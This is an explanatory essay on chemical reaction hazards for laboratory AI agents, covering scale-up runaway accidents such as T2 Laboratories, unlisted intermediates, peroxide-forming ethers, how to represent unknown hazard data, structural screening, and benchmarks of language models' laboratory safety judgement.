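A large, unstirred mass loses heat even more slowly, because heat has to travel from the centre to the edge. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance. ESCIS calculated how much a decomposing material would heat itself in containers of different sizes, with the surroundings kept at the starting temperature. The material's adiabatic temperature rise was 200 °C.

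| Starting temperature | 0.5 kg | 50 kg | 5,000 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 °C | Warms by 191 °C in 0.9 hours | 200 °C in 0.9 hours | 200 °C in 0.9 hours |
| 100 °C | 5.8 °C in 8 hours | 200 °C in 7.4 hours | 200 °C in 7.4 hours |
| 75 °C | 0.5 °C in 12 hours | 13 °C in 120 hours | 200 °C in 64 hours |

At 75 °C, half a kilogram warms by half a degree, but five tonnes of the same material explodes in under three days. ESCIS concludes that thermal stability is not a constant property of a material. A supplier's entry in the stability field in section 10 of the SDS can therefore be accurate for a bottle or a drum but may not hold for a tank.

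One of the accidents in the booklet happened this way. A technical problem on a Friday evening left workers unable to finish emptying a reactor that had held 2,600 kg of a molten intermediate, so they kept the melt there, unstirred, over the weekend. They knew the melt lost about 1% of its purity per day at 90 °C and accepted the loss. But that figure came from a laboratory test at constant temperature, in which the heat of decomposition could escape. In the reactor the heat built up, and the vessel burst on Sunday evening.

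### Stirring, dosing time and pressure

Stirring brings the reactants together and carries heat to the vessel wall. According to ESCIS, a 2.5 cubic metre steel reactor full of sulfuric acid, with coolant 10 °C colder than the acid, can remove 9.8 W/kg at normal stirring speed and 6.9 W/kg at half that speed. If the stirrer stops, heat removal falls much further.

Poor mixing can also let reactants accumulate in separate layers. In another accident from the booklet, a batch followed the usual recipe and differed only in the height of the stirrer. Someone had moved the stirrer to its highest position during an earlier check, which left it above the liquid at the start of the batch, so the two reactants formed layers. The temperature sensor was in the cold lower layer, so the control system turned the heating up fully. As more of both reactants flowed in, the liquid rose to the stirrer, which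 mixed the heated layers and started the reaction. The mixture then got hot enough to decompose, and the reactor's cover ruptured.

A larger vessel often needs a longer dosing time, the time over which a chemist adds a reactant. In a small flask, it may be safe to add a reagent over ten minutes. If the reaction releases 300 kJ/kg and happens as fast as the reagent is added, the average heat output is 500 W/kg. The 2.5 cubic metre reactor, which removes 9.8 W/kg, would need about eight and a half hours to remove that heat. Colder coolant would shorten this, but not enough to make a ten-minute addition safe. An eight-hour addition also gives side reactions more time, so the larger procedure may not give the same product.

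Plants have a commercial incentive to finish batches faster. In *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, Zhou and Matias (2026) proved that, under their assumptions, the fastest schedule never spends any length of time actively cooling the mixture below its permitted temperature. Their design slows the feed when the cooling system is overloaded. But an agent that only tried to minimise batch time would push the process to whatever temperature limit it had, so that limit would need to allow for a cooling failure.

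Pressure depends on the vessel as well as the reaction. In an open flask, boiling solvent carries heat away and can hold the temperature near the boiling point for a while. In a sealed vessel the vapour can't leave, so the temperature and pressure rise together, and any gas from the reaction adds to the pressure. A relief device that opens at a higher pressure can be more dangerous, because it lets the reaction get hotter first. In one of Stoessel's examples, a safety valve set at 0.5 bar would open at 79 °C, when the reaction is releasing heat at 240 W/kg. Set at 4 bar, it would open at 125 °C, when the reaction is releasing 450 W/kg. The mixture becomes unstable at about 90 °C, so only the lower setting would open the valve before that point.

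### The T2 Laboratories explosion

T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida. On 19 December 2007, its reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds (640 kg) of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) shows how success at small scale can mislead.

One of T2's owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. None of them needed cooling, and some needed extra heat. The plant's reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. A vessel that size has about one twenty-first of the surface area per litre of a one-litre vessel of the same shape. The first full-size batch released unexpected heat, so T2 added cooling to that step. Two more of the first ten batches overheated. The company changed the recipe each time instead of repeating one to find the cause, and in 2005 it increased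 the batch size by a third.

The failed step reacted molten sodium with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme, at about 177 °C. On the day of the accident, the operator reported a problem with the cooling system, which had no backup and could fail if a single valve stuck. The mixture overheated, and above 199 °C the sodium began to react with the solvent as well. When investigators reproduced this in a sealed test cell, the second reaction heated the mixture at up to 1,300 °C per minute and burst the cell.

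The test batches in the glass reactor had never gone above 193 °C, 6 °C below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. They had shown that the chemistry worked at normal temperatures, but not what would happen if the mixture got hotter. A small vessel that loses heat easily is unlikely to overheat by accident, so an uneventful small run is weak evidence that a large one will be safe.

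Uneventful large runs are little better as evidence. T2 completed 133 batches at the increased size before the explosion, but a batch in which the cooling works doesn't test what happens when it fails. If the cooling failed dangerously in one batch out of 200, there would be about a 51% chance (0.995¹³³) of completing 133 batches without an accident. By the end of 2007, T2 was making three batches a week, so 200 batches would take about 15 months.

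Small samples can give good evidence if the equipment is designed for the purpose. CSB's test cell held only 116 mL, but the apparatus retained almost all the heat, as a large reactor would. A similar test before T2 built its plant would probably have revealed the second reaction.

Looking up the ingredients would have shown that sodium reacts violently with water, and the local fire department had held drills for a sodium emergency at the site, but the explosion did not involve water. Checking pairs of ingredients might not have helped either, because the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet was designed to count only reactions below 100 °C. CSB found no published information on the reactivity hazards of this process, although an old patent suggested that sodium and diglyme could react at temperatures slightly above T2's operating temperature.

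The relief system was also designed for normal operation. Employees said that its rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts to release pressure, was set at 400 pounds per square inch. CSB calculated that once the second reaction had begun, a disk of any size at that setting probably couldn't have saved the reactor. A disk of the same size as the original, but set at 75 pounds per square inch, would probably have burst during the first reaction and let the solvent boil off, carrying heat away.

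In 2004, MFG Chemical in Georgia made a mistake similar to T2's. It scaled up a process from a 30-gallon reactor to a 4,000-gallon one without allowing for the difference in heat removal, and it also changed the recipe. The runaway reaction released a toxic vapour that sent 154 people to hospital.

### The Texas Tech explosion

Quantity also matters at the bench, and for some materials the reason has little to do with heat loss. In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and injured an eye when a compound detonated. The student's group was studying potentially explosive materials so that security services could learn to detect them. CSB's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes how the amount of the compound had grown.

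The injured student and a first-year colleague had been making 50 to 300 milligrams at a time. They needed more for a full set of tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once. They had found that small amounts didn't ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and assumed a larger amount would behave the same way. The student was stirring the hexane-wet material without goggles when it exploded.

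Unlike thermal runaway, a detonation can start from friction or impact without gradual warming, so the time to maximum rate gives no warning of it. The energy released still grows with mass, so 10 grams releases a hundred times as much as 100 milligrams. A few uneventful tests on tiny samples are also weak evidence that a material won't explode. If it exploded in 2% of tests, ten tests in a row would pass without incident about 82% of the time.

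The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but they had told only some students, and nobody had written it down. None of the students whom investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. After the accident, a safety board for the wider research programme recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams, based on US Navy guidance that this amount could injure someone but not cause permanent harm. Texas Tech chose 50 milligrams for its own laboratories.

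A limit like this is easy to build into a lab agent, which could refuse to plan any batch above it, but the agent would have to check the amount as well as the substance's name. Such a limit might have prevented an earlier near miss in the same research group, when a student used the wrong units and made 30 grams of an explosive material.

The agent also can't rely on the published procedure for a warning. Sigmann, in *Communicating Safety Information*, cites a 2016 survey of the author guidelines of 726 chemistry journals. Only 8% of the journals used any of the words "caution", "hazard", "safety" or "danger". The American Chemical Society has since tightened its rules, but many of the procedures an agent finds will predate that change. Science of Synthesis, a reference work on synthetic methods, includes a warning that scaling up its procedures carries additional risks. An agent that extracts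 only the steps and quantities would miss it.

### A mixing tank with no intended reaction

The previous cases involved chemicals that people knew to be reactive. At AIChE's 2005 annual meeting, Hendershot and Ness of the chemical company Rohm and Haas described a different kind of accident. A small plant was dissolving one organic compound in another in a tank. The process involved no intended reaction, so the tank had steam heating but no cooling.

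The plant had run at about 95 °C for years before it moved the operation to a new tank, further from the next piece of equipment. Engineers raised the mixing temperature to 130 °C to make up for the heat lost along the longer pipe. A review team found no hazard in the change. The safety data sheets listed both materials as stable at that temperature, and the less stable of the two was stable up to about 180 °C.

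In the first batch, the mixture decomposed. The pressure burst the tank's rupture disk and bent the vessel, but nobody was hurt. Laboratory tests on leftover samples showed that the mixture decomposed at about 130 °C, roughly 50 °C below the limit for either material alone. The data sheets described the pure materials correctly. An agent that looked up both materials would have reached the same conclusion as the review team.

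The two materials did have warning signs, since one contained energetic groups with oxygen and the other had carbon–carbon double bonds. Hendershot and Ness advise testing mixtures that contain structures like these, because such mixtures can decompose at lower temperatures than their ingredients. After the accident, the company looked for similar mixtures elsewhere in the plant and found several that needed testing.

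They also describe an accident with a laboratory reactor that was meant to contain an organic material, hydrogen peroxide and sodium hydroxide. Someone added too little sodium hydroxide or none at all, and the oxidation went so fast that the reactor burst inside its fume hood. Sodium hydroxide is corrosive, so a check that counted hazardous ingredients would have rated the dangerous mixture as safer than the intended one.

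Even the 130 °C measured for the mixing tank isn't a safe operating limit. ESCIS warns that the temperature at which an instrument first detects decomposition depends on the instrument's sensitivity and heating rate. Slower decomposition below that temperature can still build up heat in a large tank. Hendershot and Ness suspect that even the original temperature was too close to 130 °C.

*Criticality classes for physical operations* (Stoessel, 2025) has since adapted the classes to operations like mixing and drying. Because no reaction is intended, the main danger is heating that fails to stop rather than a loss of cooling. The check therefore compares the highest temperature the heating system can reach with the temperature at which the material becomes unstable. For this tank, that would have meant comparing the steam temperature with the temperature at which the mixture becomes unstable.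 Neither supplier had any reason to test the mixture's stability.

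## Intermediates and compounds with no database entry

Both materials in that mixing tank had safety data sheets. Laboratory work also involves substances that nobody looks up because they form in the flask or on the shelf and aren't on any ingredient list. Other compounds are so new or obscure that a lookup finds nothing. An agent can catch an unlisted substance by predicting that it will form and then looking it up, but it needs other evidence for a compound with no record.

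### Diazonium salts and other unlisted substances

An intermediate forms during a reaction sequence and is consumed before the end. Diazonium salts are the standard example of a dangerous intermediate. Chemists make them from aromatic amines on the way to azo dyes and many other products. When dry, many can explode from heat, friction or impact. In solution, they decompose as they warm up, releasing heat and nitrogen gas. Chemists therefore usually keep them cold and in solution, and use them straight away.

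A dye procedure might list the amine, sodium nitrite, an acid and a fourth compound that reacts with the diazonium salt to form the dye. An agent that looks up these four compounds and the dye gets five records, but none describes the diazonium salt. If the cooling fails, 10 mmol of the salt could release about a quarter of a litre of nitrogen, as much gas as the bicarbonate in the sealed vial, and would also heat the mixture.

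The danger also depends on how much of the intermediate is present at any moment. A flask may hold the whole batch, while continuous-flow equipment can make the salt in a narrow tube and use it up soon afterwards, so that only a little is present.

Reactions also form by-products. Brominating an aromatic compound with bromine, for example, releases hydrogen bromide, a corrosive gas. An overheated mixture may decompose and give off other unlisted substances, including toxic gases such as carbon monoxide. Section 10 of the SDS covers the decomposition products of the supplier's own material, but not those of a mixture the supplier never anticipated.

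### What reaction predictors leave out

Agents often rely on software to predict what a reaction will produce. *Beyond Major Product Prediction* (Joung, Fong and colleagues, 2024) explains that conventional models predict only the major product. These models learn from databases of reactants and products, which generally lack impurities because chemists don't report them. A hazard lookup that starts from the model's output therefore omits the impurities too.

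Route planners, which work backwards from a target compound to available starting materials, have a similar gap. They list the compounds between steps, but usually not those that form and disappear within a step. *DeepRetro* (2025) describes a planner that uses a language model and warns that the planner could suggest reactions with unsafe reagents or conditions.

Counting atoms can identify some of the missing by-products. In the SciToolAgent demonstration, the agent combined salicylic acid (C₇H₆O₃) with acetic anhydride (C₄H₆O₃) and looked up the predicted product, aspirin (C₉H₈O₄). Subtracting aspirin's atoms from the starting materials' atoms leaves C₂H₄O₂. That is the formula of acetic acid, a flammable and corrosive liquid that the agent never submitted to its safety check. This subtraction can't reveal an intermediate, because an intermediate's atoms end up in the final products.

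Predicting a reaction one step at a time can reveal both intermediates and compounds with no database entry. Joung and colleagues used hand-written rules to fill in the missing steps of about 1.3 million reactions from patents, then trained models to predict each next step. The models predicted by-products such as hydrogen bromide, and some plausible impurities. The best model got 89% of individual steps right with its top prediction, and 84% of complete sequences. But the rules covered only 86 reaction types, which account for about 30% of the reactions in the database. Some models also reached the right product by adding atoms that were not in the starting mixture, such as a palladium catalyst.

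A later model from the same group, FlowER, prevents this by tracking every atom and electron. *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws* (Joung, Fong and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a model that writes structures as text. The text-based model kept the number of heavy atoms (those other than hydrogen) constant in only 31% of its single-step predictions, although all its training reactions were balanced. FlowER can also suggest side products and impurities, because repeated runs on the same reactants can produce different outcomes.

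In one example, FlowER predicted how an acid and an amine would combine using each of several alternative reagents. The main product was the same each time, but the by-products and intermediates differed. One of the reagents, BOP, is known to leave behind HMPA, a possible human carcinogen. Looking up only the acid, the amine and the product would miss HMPA. But FlowER doesn't explicitly account for temperature or concentration, so its predictions can help identify which substances to look up but not how much of each will be present.

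Similar tools exist for solids. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent a table of 17.4 billion calculated reactions between stable compounds. One common way to make barium titanate, a ceramic, is to heat barium carbonate with titanium dioxide. In the table, barium oxide, which forms from the carbonate during heating, reacts with barium titanate to give Ba₂TiO₄. Experiments on this route have found the same intermediate.

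The table is less suited to dangerous intermediates because many of them are unstable, and its 17.4 billion reactions start from stable compounds. Its creators can add unstable compounds. They treat the table as a source of candidate reactions and expect the agent to find hazard information elsewhere.

### Peroxides in stored ethers

Some hazardous substances form before the procedure begins. Ethers such as diethyl ether and tetrahydrofuran react slowly with oxygen in the air to form peroxides, which can explode when concentrated. Peroxides evaporate less easily than the ether, so they stay behind when a chemist distils it. If a chemist boils a litre of ether containing 0.01% peroxide down to 10 mL, the remaining liquid contains about 1% peroxide, assuming none decomposes.

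A fresh bottle and an old one have the same name and CAS number, so a lookup returns the same record for both. Their peroxide hazard can differ, depending on when each was opened, how it was stored and whether it still contains enough stabiliser. Suppliers often add a stabiliser to slow peroxide formation, but it runs out over time, and distillation removes it.

The EU's rules for section 10, published on EUR-Lex, require suppliers to explain the safety significance of any change in a product's appearance. Crystals around the cap of an ether bottle can be a sign of peroxides, and nobody should try to open such a bottle. A chemist may notice the crystals, but an agent that sends a robot to collect the bottle probably won't.

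To catch this hazard, the agent needs the laboratory's inventory as well as a chemical database. If the inventory records each bottle's opening date and latest peroxide test, a simple rule can block distillation of any peroxide-forming solvent that has not been tested recently.

### Four meanings of an empty result

PubChem provides a laboratory safety summary only for compounds with a GHS classification, which most known compounds lack. The EU's classification inventory held 147,633 compounds when researchers collected data for *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation of substances*. The CAS Registry passed 250 million substances in April 2021, according to *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021*, or about 1,700 for every compound in the EU inventory.

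An agent will find hazard data far more often than this ratio suggests, because chemists mostly buy common reagents. It is much less likely to find data for the compounds it makes from them.

A lookup that returns no hazard codes can mean several things, and only one of them is reassuring.

| Case | What happened | What the agent learns about the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | The database doesn't contain the compound | Nothing |
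| Entry without hazard data | The database has a structure and perhaps a boiling point, but no classification | Nothing |
| Assessed and not classified | Someone compared evidence with the GHS criteria, and the compound didn't meet them | Some reassurance, for that hazard class only |
| Classified | The compound met the criteria | The type of hazard and usually its severity |

A program that reads only hazard codes can't tell the first three rows apart, because GHS has no code for "safe". *Leveraging heterogeneous data from GHS toxicity annotations, molecular and protein target descriptors* points out that even the mildest GHS category for acute toxicity covers a limited range of doses, so no category means "non-toxic".

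Japan's classifications distinguish between reasons why a substance may have no hazard category. NITE's *FAQ* explains that "Classification not possible" means that the classifiers had too little data or none. "Not classified" means that they had enough data and the substance fitted no category, or that the evidence was unclear. "Not applicable" means that the hazard class doesn't apply, for example because the substance is a liquid and the class is for solids. NITE adds that a substance without a hazard category is not necessarily safe.

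A material can be rated "Not classified" for a hazard it has. *GHS Classification Guidance for Enterprises* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, gives the example of calcium nitrate tetrahydrate, an oxidising material whose GHS result is "Not classified" because it falls outside the transport category for oxidising solids.

One compound can also have a different status for each hazard. For inhalation toxicity, NITE lists one liquid as "Not applicable" for gas, "Classification not possible" for vapour and Category 4 for dust or mist. The magnesium chlorate record listed two health hazards but gave no information on fire hazards. An agent therefore needs to record a separate status for each hazard class.

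Treating missing data as "no hazard" is wrong because the data would be missing whether or not the compound was dangerous. Suppose 10% of a group of new compounds are explosive, and a test detects 95% of those with no false alarms. A negative test lowers a compound's chance of being explosive from 10% to about 0.6%. An empty lookup leaves it at 10% because the database has no data on any compound in the group. The actual risk could be higher, since unstable compounds are harder to isolate and sell and so may be less likely to have a record.

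### How a tool should return "unknown"

A well-designed lookup tool would return a status for each hazard class, with the source and date. If it found nothing, it would also report why. According to the documentation for *extr_pubchem_ghs*, a function that extracts GHS codes, a PubChem lookup makes one query for the compound's number and a second for its data.

If the first query fails, the agent could try another name or a CAS number. If the second finds no hazard data, the agent needs another source. If the server didn't respond, the agent should try again. If a program returns an empty list in all three cases, the agent can't tell which one occurred.

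Other hazard schemes already have a value for missing information. Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen Qualifying Polymer Constituent/Component Hazard Criteria* (2018) separates "Data Gap" from "Low", and a low rating for cancer requires adequate data with negative results. An EPA hazard tool has an "inconclusive" rating and cites an authority for every rating, according to *Preliminary Identification of PFAS and Other Emerging Contaminants*, a study of river pollution that used the tool.

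EU law provides a more detailed model. If a safety data sheet states that a product is not classified for a health hazard, it must give one of four reasons: no data, no technical way to obtain data, inconclusive data, or conclusive data that don't meet the criteria. A developer could use these reasons as status codes.

A language model that rewrites a tool's output may fill in a value where the tool correctly returned "unknown". In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026) had four models extract information from ten safety data sheets, with instructions to write "null" when information was missing. The most accurate set-up, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, still filled in 11% of the fields that should have been empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same style of prompt, filled in 19%.

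If errors were independent, an 11% error rate would give a sheet with ten empty fields about a 69% chance of gaining at least one invented entry. These models are old, and current ones probably do better, but a program can avoid the problem by copying the status from the database without passing it through a model.

The agent also needs instructions for what to do next, because stopping at every unknown would prevent it from making almost any new compound. A common laboratory rule is to treat a substance of unknown toxicity as toxic, which affects the protective equipment and the amount used but doesn't forbid the work. For explosion and fire hazards, the agent can examine the compound's structure or ask for a test.

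### ChemCrow's gap-filling rule and its new compound

ChemCrow's SafetySummary tool lets the model fill in missing data if the output indicates that it has done so. Bran and colleagues present this as a strength because the user gets a complete summary.

The model's guess may well be useful, particularly if the model recognises a dangerous chemical group. But only a phrase in the summary discloses that it is a guess, and that phrase can disappear when the agent shortens the summary or passes it to another program. It would be safer to leave the hazard status as "unknown" and put the guess in a separate field marked as a model estimate. The description of ExplosiveCheck mentions no separate result for a molecule without a GHS rating.

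This matters for ChemCrow's own research. In one experiment, a chemist used it to help find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of particular wavelengths. ChemCrow trained a model on 20,247 chromophore-solvent combinations to predict the wavelength a molecule would absorb most strongly. A separate program generated candidates by applying 50 reaction rules to chemicals available at a robotic laboratory.

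Bran and colleagues report that they kept only molecules that they could not find in patents or PubChem and that the laboratory could make from its stock. This left 35 candidates, one of which they synthesised. A PubChem lookup would therefore have returned nothing for any of the 35. An agent that searches for new compounds will often select ones that have no hazard record.

The chosen molecule contains none of the chemical groups usually associated with explosions, so a chemist would probably not have worried about it. The synthesis also went through an isolated intermediate, which a check of only the starting materials and final product would have missed.

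### Screening a compound by its structure

The simplest structural check searches a molecule for functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how it reacts. Azides, peroxides and diazonium groups are warning signs, as are several nitro groups in a small molecule. ChemCrow already had a tool that lists functional groups, but Bran and colleagues classed it as a general molecule tool rather than a safety tool.

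These alerts produce many false alarms. The blood-pressure drug nifedipine contains a nitro group, for example, but people take it as a tablet. The alerts also miss any hazard that isn't on the list, and a list written for organic molecules may not cover inorganic solids.

Pires and colleagues asked an agent for a non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell, and it chose Sr₂ZnP₂, a solid that researchers had made only once. The agent had toxicity data for each element, but many metal phosphides release phosphine, a highly toxic gas, on contact with water or acid. Checking strontium, zinc and phosphorus separately wouldn't reveal this, but a rule for phosphides as a class would.

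Oxygen balance measures whether a molecule contains enough oxygen to burn its own carbon and hydrogen completely:

Oxygen balance (%) = −1600 × (2C + H/2 − O) / M

C, H and O are the numbers of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms, and M is the molecular weight. Zero means the molecule contains exactly enough oxygen to burn completely, and a negative value means it contains too little. Molecules with values near zero can release a lot of energy without any air. For TNT (C₇H₅N₃O₆, molecular weight 227), the result is −1600 × (14 + 2.5 − 6) / 227, or −74%.

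Citric acid has an oxygen balance of −75% but isn't explosive, because its oxygen is already bonded to carbon and hydrogen and has little energy left to release. Oxygen balance can also miss a real hazard. Phenyl azide can explode when heated, but it contains no oxygen, and its balance of −195% is close to ethanol's −208%. Oxygen balance is therefore useful only when considered together with functional groups.

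Calculating the energy directly gives a better estimate. CHETAH, a program from the standards organisation ASTM, adds up standard contributions from a molecule's structural groups to estimate its heat of formation. It then calculates how much energy the molecule could release by decomposing into the most stable products. For pure hydrogen peroxide, the difference between its heat of formation and that of water is 98 kJ per mole, or about 2.9 kJ per gram. A third of that energy would warm a material with a heat capacity of 2 J/(g K) by nearly 500 K.

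This calculation shows how much energy a compound can release, but not how easily it releases it, which for hydrogen peroxide can depend on a trace of rust. The method also needs a value for every structural group, and unusual compounds may contain groups with no measured value.

### Why similar compounds can have different hazards

An agent could instead look for a known compound with a similar structure. The usual measure, Tanimoto similarity, divides the number of structural features two molecules share by the number of distinct features found in either. If each has 20 features and they share 11, the similarity is 11 / (20 + 20 − 11), or 0.38. The new chromophore's three closest matches in ChemCrow's training data scored between 0.37 and 0.39, so even the closest shared well under half of the pair's combined features.

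Higher similarity scores don't guarantee similar hazards, because a small structural change can affect the part of the molecule that causes the hazard. Diisopropyl ether forms peroxides quickly in storage, whereas the related solvent methyl tert-butyl ether forms them much more slowly. Peroxides form most easily at a carbon bonded to the ether's oxygen, one hydrogen and two other carbons. Diisopropyl ether has two such carbons and methyl tert-butyl ether has none, but a general similarity score gives them no extra weight.

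Groups within a molecule can also stabilise each other, so counting the dangerous groups isn't enough. Davis, Ullberg and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Learning for Robust Prediction of Thermal Stability*, used a model to examine changes to TATB, a heat-resistant explosive. The model predicted that replacing one type of side group with another would lower the decomposition temperature by 226 °C. The original groups form hydrogen bonds with their neighbours, and the replacements probably do so less effectively.

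EU rules allow suppliers to use toxicity data from a similar substance if they identify it and state that data on the product itself are missing. An agent should do the same, so that a chemist can judge whether the comparison is reasonable.

### Ranking compounds by thermal stability

Machine-learning models can combine many structural features. Davis and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, first trained models to predict the temperature at which a compound decomposes. The best had an average error of 49 °C. If the decomposition rate doubles with every 10 °C, that is about a thirtyfold error in the rate.

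The data were part of the problem, because measured decomposition temperatures depend on the heating rate, the sample size and whether the experimenter reports the start or the peak of the decomposition. The researchers therefore trained the models to predict the difference in decomposition temperature between two molecules. The sign of the difference shows which compound is more stable.

They trained on 858 of their 915 molecules and kept the other 57 for testing. Those 57 form 1,596 pairs. A neural network ordered 87% of the pairs correctly, and a simpler model that used calculated properties ordered 86% correctly, so each got about 200 wrong. Both models made more errors on compounds with similar decomposition temperatures, and almost none when the temperatures differed by more than about 250 °C.

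Oxygen balance was the most influential property in the simpler model, followed by two measures of bond strength. But the other 183 properties together mattered much more, and Davis and colleagues warn against using any single property as a substitute for thermal stability.

The result is most useful for choosing between candidates. It applies to energetic materials, such as explosives, that contain only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. Most diazonium salts are excluded because they contain an ion such as chloride. A correct ranking also does not give a safe operating temperature. A chemist can add the predicted difference to a known compound's decomposition temperature, but the resulting estimate has its own error.

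These models also describe compounds on their own. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) uses a dataset of decomposition temperatures for 565 compounds, from which earlier researchers had removed all mixtures. A model trained only on such data has no examples of two materials that are less stable together than apart, as they were in the mixing tank.

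### When to test a few milligrams

Differential scanning calorimetry can replace much of this guesswork. A technician heats a few milligrams of the material in a sealed pan and measures the heat it absorbs or releases to estimate the temperature at which decomposition starts and how much energy it produces. At 3 kJ per gram, a 5 mg sample releases only 15 J, while a 10 g batch would release 30 kJ.

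The test is most worthwhile when a compound has a warning group or a high estimated energy, and the procedure will heat, dry, concentrate or scale it up. For a compound like the ChemCrow chromophore, with no warning groups and a first batch of well under a gram, structural screening is probably enough to begin with. The sample should be whatever the procedure will heat, because if the compound stays in solution with a catalyst, testing the pure solid could miss the hazard.

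The record of a negative result should include the limits of the test. EU rules for section 9 of the SDS provide a good format. A supplier that observed no decomposition must give the highest temperature reached, as in "no decomposition observed up to x °C". An agent can compare that figure with the planned temperature, which it couldn't do with a plain "stable". The agent would still need a margin for slower decomposition that the instrument missed.

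Chemists have to make a compound before they can test it, so they always rely on prediction for the first batch, which should be as small as possible. If they can't safely isolate an intermediate, they need to test it in solution. Sensitivity to friction and impact requires separate tests, and calorimetry doesn't measure toxicity.

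## Whether a language model can supply what the lookup lacks

The language model that runs the agent could supply some of the prediction that a first batch needs, and this is the strongest objection to the case against lookups. Records alone can't distinguish a safe procedure from a dangerous one, as the same-ingredients argument shows. But the agent's model usually writes the procedure, so it has the amounts, the order and the temperatures. A capable model might warn that bleach and acid are about to go into the same waste bottle, or that a reactant is being added too fast, whatever the records contain.

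### The case for relying on the model

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* explains that developers train language models on enormous amounts of text. That text very probably includes safety manuals and accident reports, which matters because most of the accidents in CSB's study involved hazards already described in the literature. A model may also warn a user who didn't ask about a hazard, whereas a database returns a warning only in response to the right query.

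Models can also reason about structures they have probably never seen. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* tested three models that reason before answering (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) on eight kinds of chemistry problem, including predicting reactions and working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. The models solved advanced problems without external tools. They scored 95–100% on one task, but only 74–92% on counting the carbon atoms in a molecule. An agent can avoid this weakness by using a program to count.

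Much of the remaining work is short arithmetic. The 12 bar in the sealed vial and the 150 K temperature rise each came from one line of calculation, which a model that can run code could easily do. Recognising that the calculation is needed and finding the inputs is harder. Some inputs don't exist. Nobody had measured how the contents of Rohm and Haas's mixing tank behaved at 130 °C, so a model could at best have recommended a test.

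*Risks of AI scientists* takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI scientist might carry out every step correctly and still generate a toxic gas because it may lack the foresight that human experts get from experience. The worry is reasonable, but it is about what could happen, and we need measurements to tell whether a language model can fill the gaps in the lookup.

### LabSafety Bench

LabSafety Bench, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tests whether models can identify hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. It has 404 laboratory scenarios and 765 multiple-choice questions aligned with OSHA's rules. The scenarios are the better guide to an agent's behaviour, because the model has to come up with the hazards itself, without answer options such as "chlorine gas" that give away part of the warning.

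None of the 19 models the developers tested scored above 70% on identifying hazards. The models did worse on chemistry and improper operation, which are probably the areas closest to combination and procedure hazards. One model confused additive with synergistic toxicity. A per-substance lookup wouldn't have corrected that error, because the distinction depends on how two chemicals act together.

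A model that scores 70% might approve more or fewer than 30% of dangerous procedures. It might miss a minor hazard but still stop the work because of a major one, or list nine hazards out of ten and miss the fatal one. OSHA's rules also cover much more than reactions, including protective equipment and storage, so most of the benchmark seems to test general safety knowledge. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles reaction heat or scale.

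The developers also tried giving the models help. Adding ChemCrow did not significantly improve their scores. Plain retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the closest passages to the prompt, often lowered them. The developers hypothesize that this was due to "contextual distraction", in which loosely related text draws the model away from what matters. Retrieval could also have lowered scores by supplying passages that were wrong for the question.

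*ChemCrow* (2023), the preprint that introduced the agent, argues that tools built by experts can reduce a model's false statements. The ChemCrow result is compatible with that claim. A lookup can correct a false statement about a molecule's toxicity, but if a model fails to account for a sealed flask, facts about the individual chemicals are unlikely to correct that omission.

All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. The best current models have probably passed the 70% ceiling, but a higher total score wouldn't show that they had improved equally on chemistry and improper operation.

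### LABSHIELD

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, including GPT-5.2, on 164 tasks for a laboratory robot. The researchers collected images from cameras on the robot's head, torso and wrists at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. For each task, the model receives the images and an instruction, such as approaching a particular bottle. It chooses the unsafe factors from 14 options and the hazard patterns from 12, rates the danger from 0 to 3, and writes a plan.

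Human experts prepared the reference answers. A program compares the model's choices with theirs, and GPT-4o grades the analysis and the plan. The safety score is the average of ten measures. The models also answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the same scenes.

| | Multiple-choice accuracy | Safety score | High-risk tasks rated too safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained humans | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
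| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.7% | 51.6 | 14.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of any model, but it was still almost 34 points below the humans. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model, o3, was only 13.5 points below them. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice accuracy but safety scores nearly ten points apart, so multiple-choice accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will handle a task.

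GPT-5.2 missed hazards and raised false alarms. On average, it found 61% of the hazard patterns on the experts' list, but only 26% of the patterns it named were on that list. A chemist reading its warnings would have to pick out the real hazards from many false alarms, as with a check that flags every hazardous ingredient.

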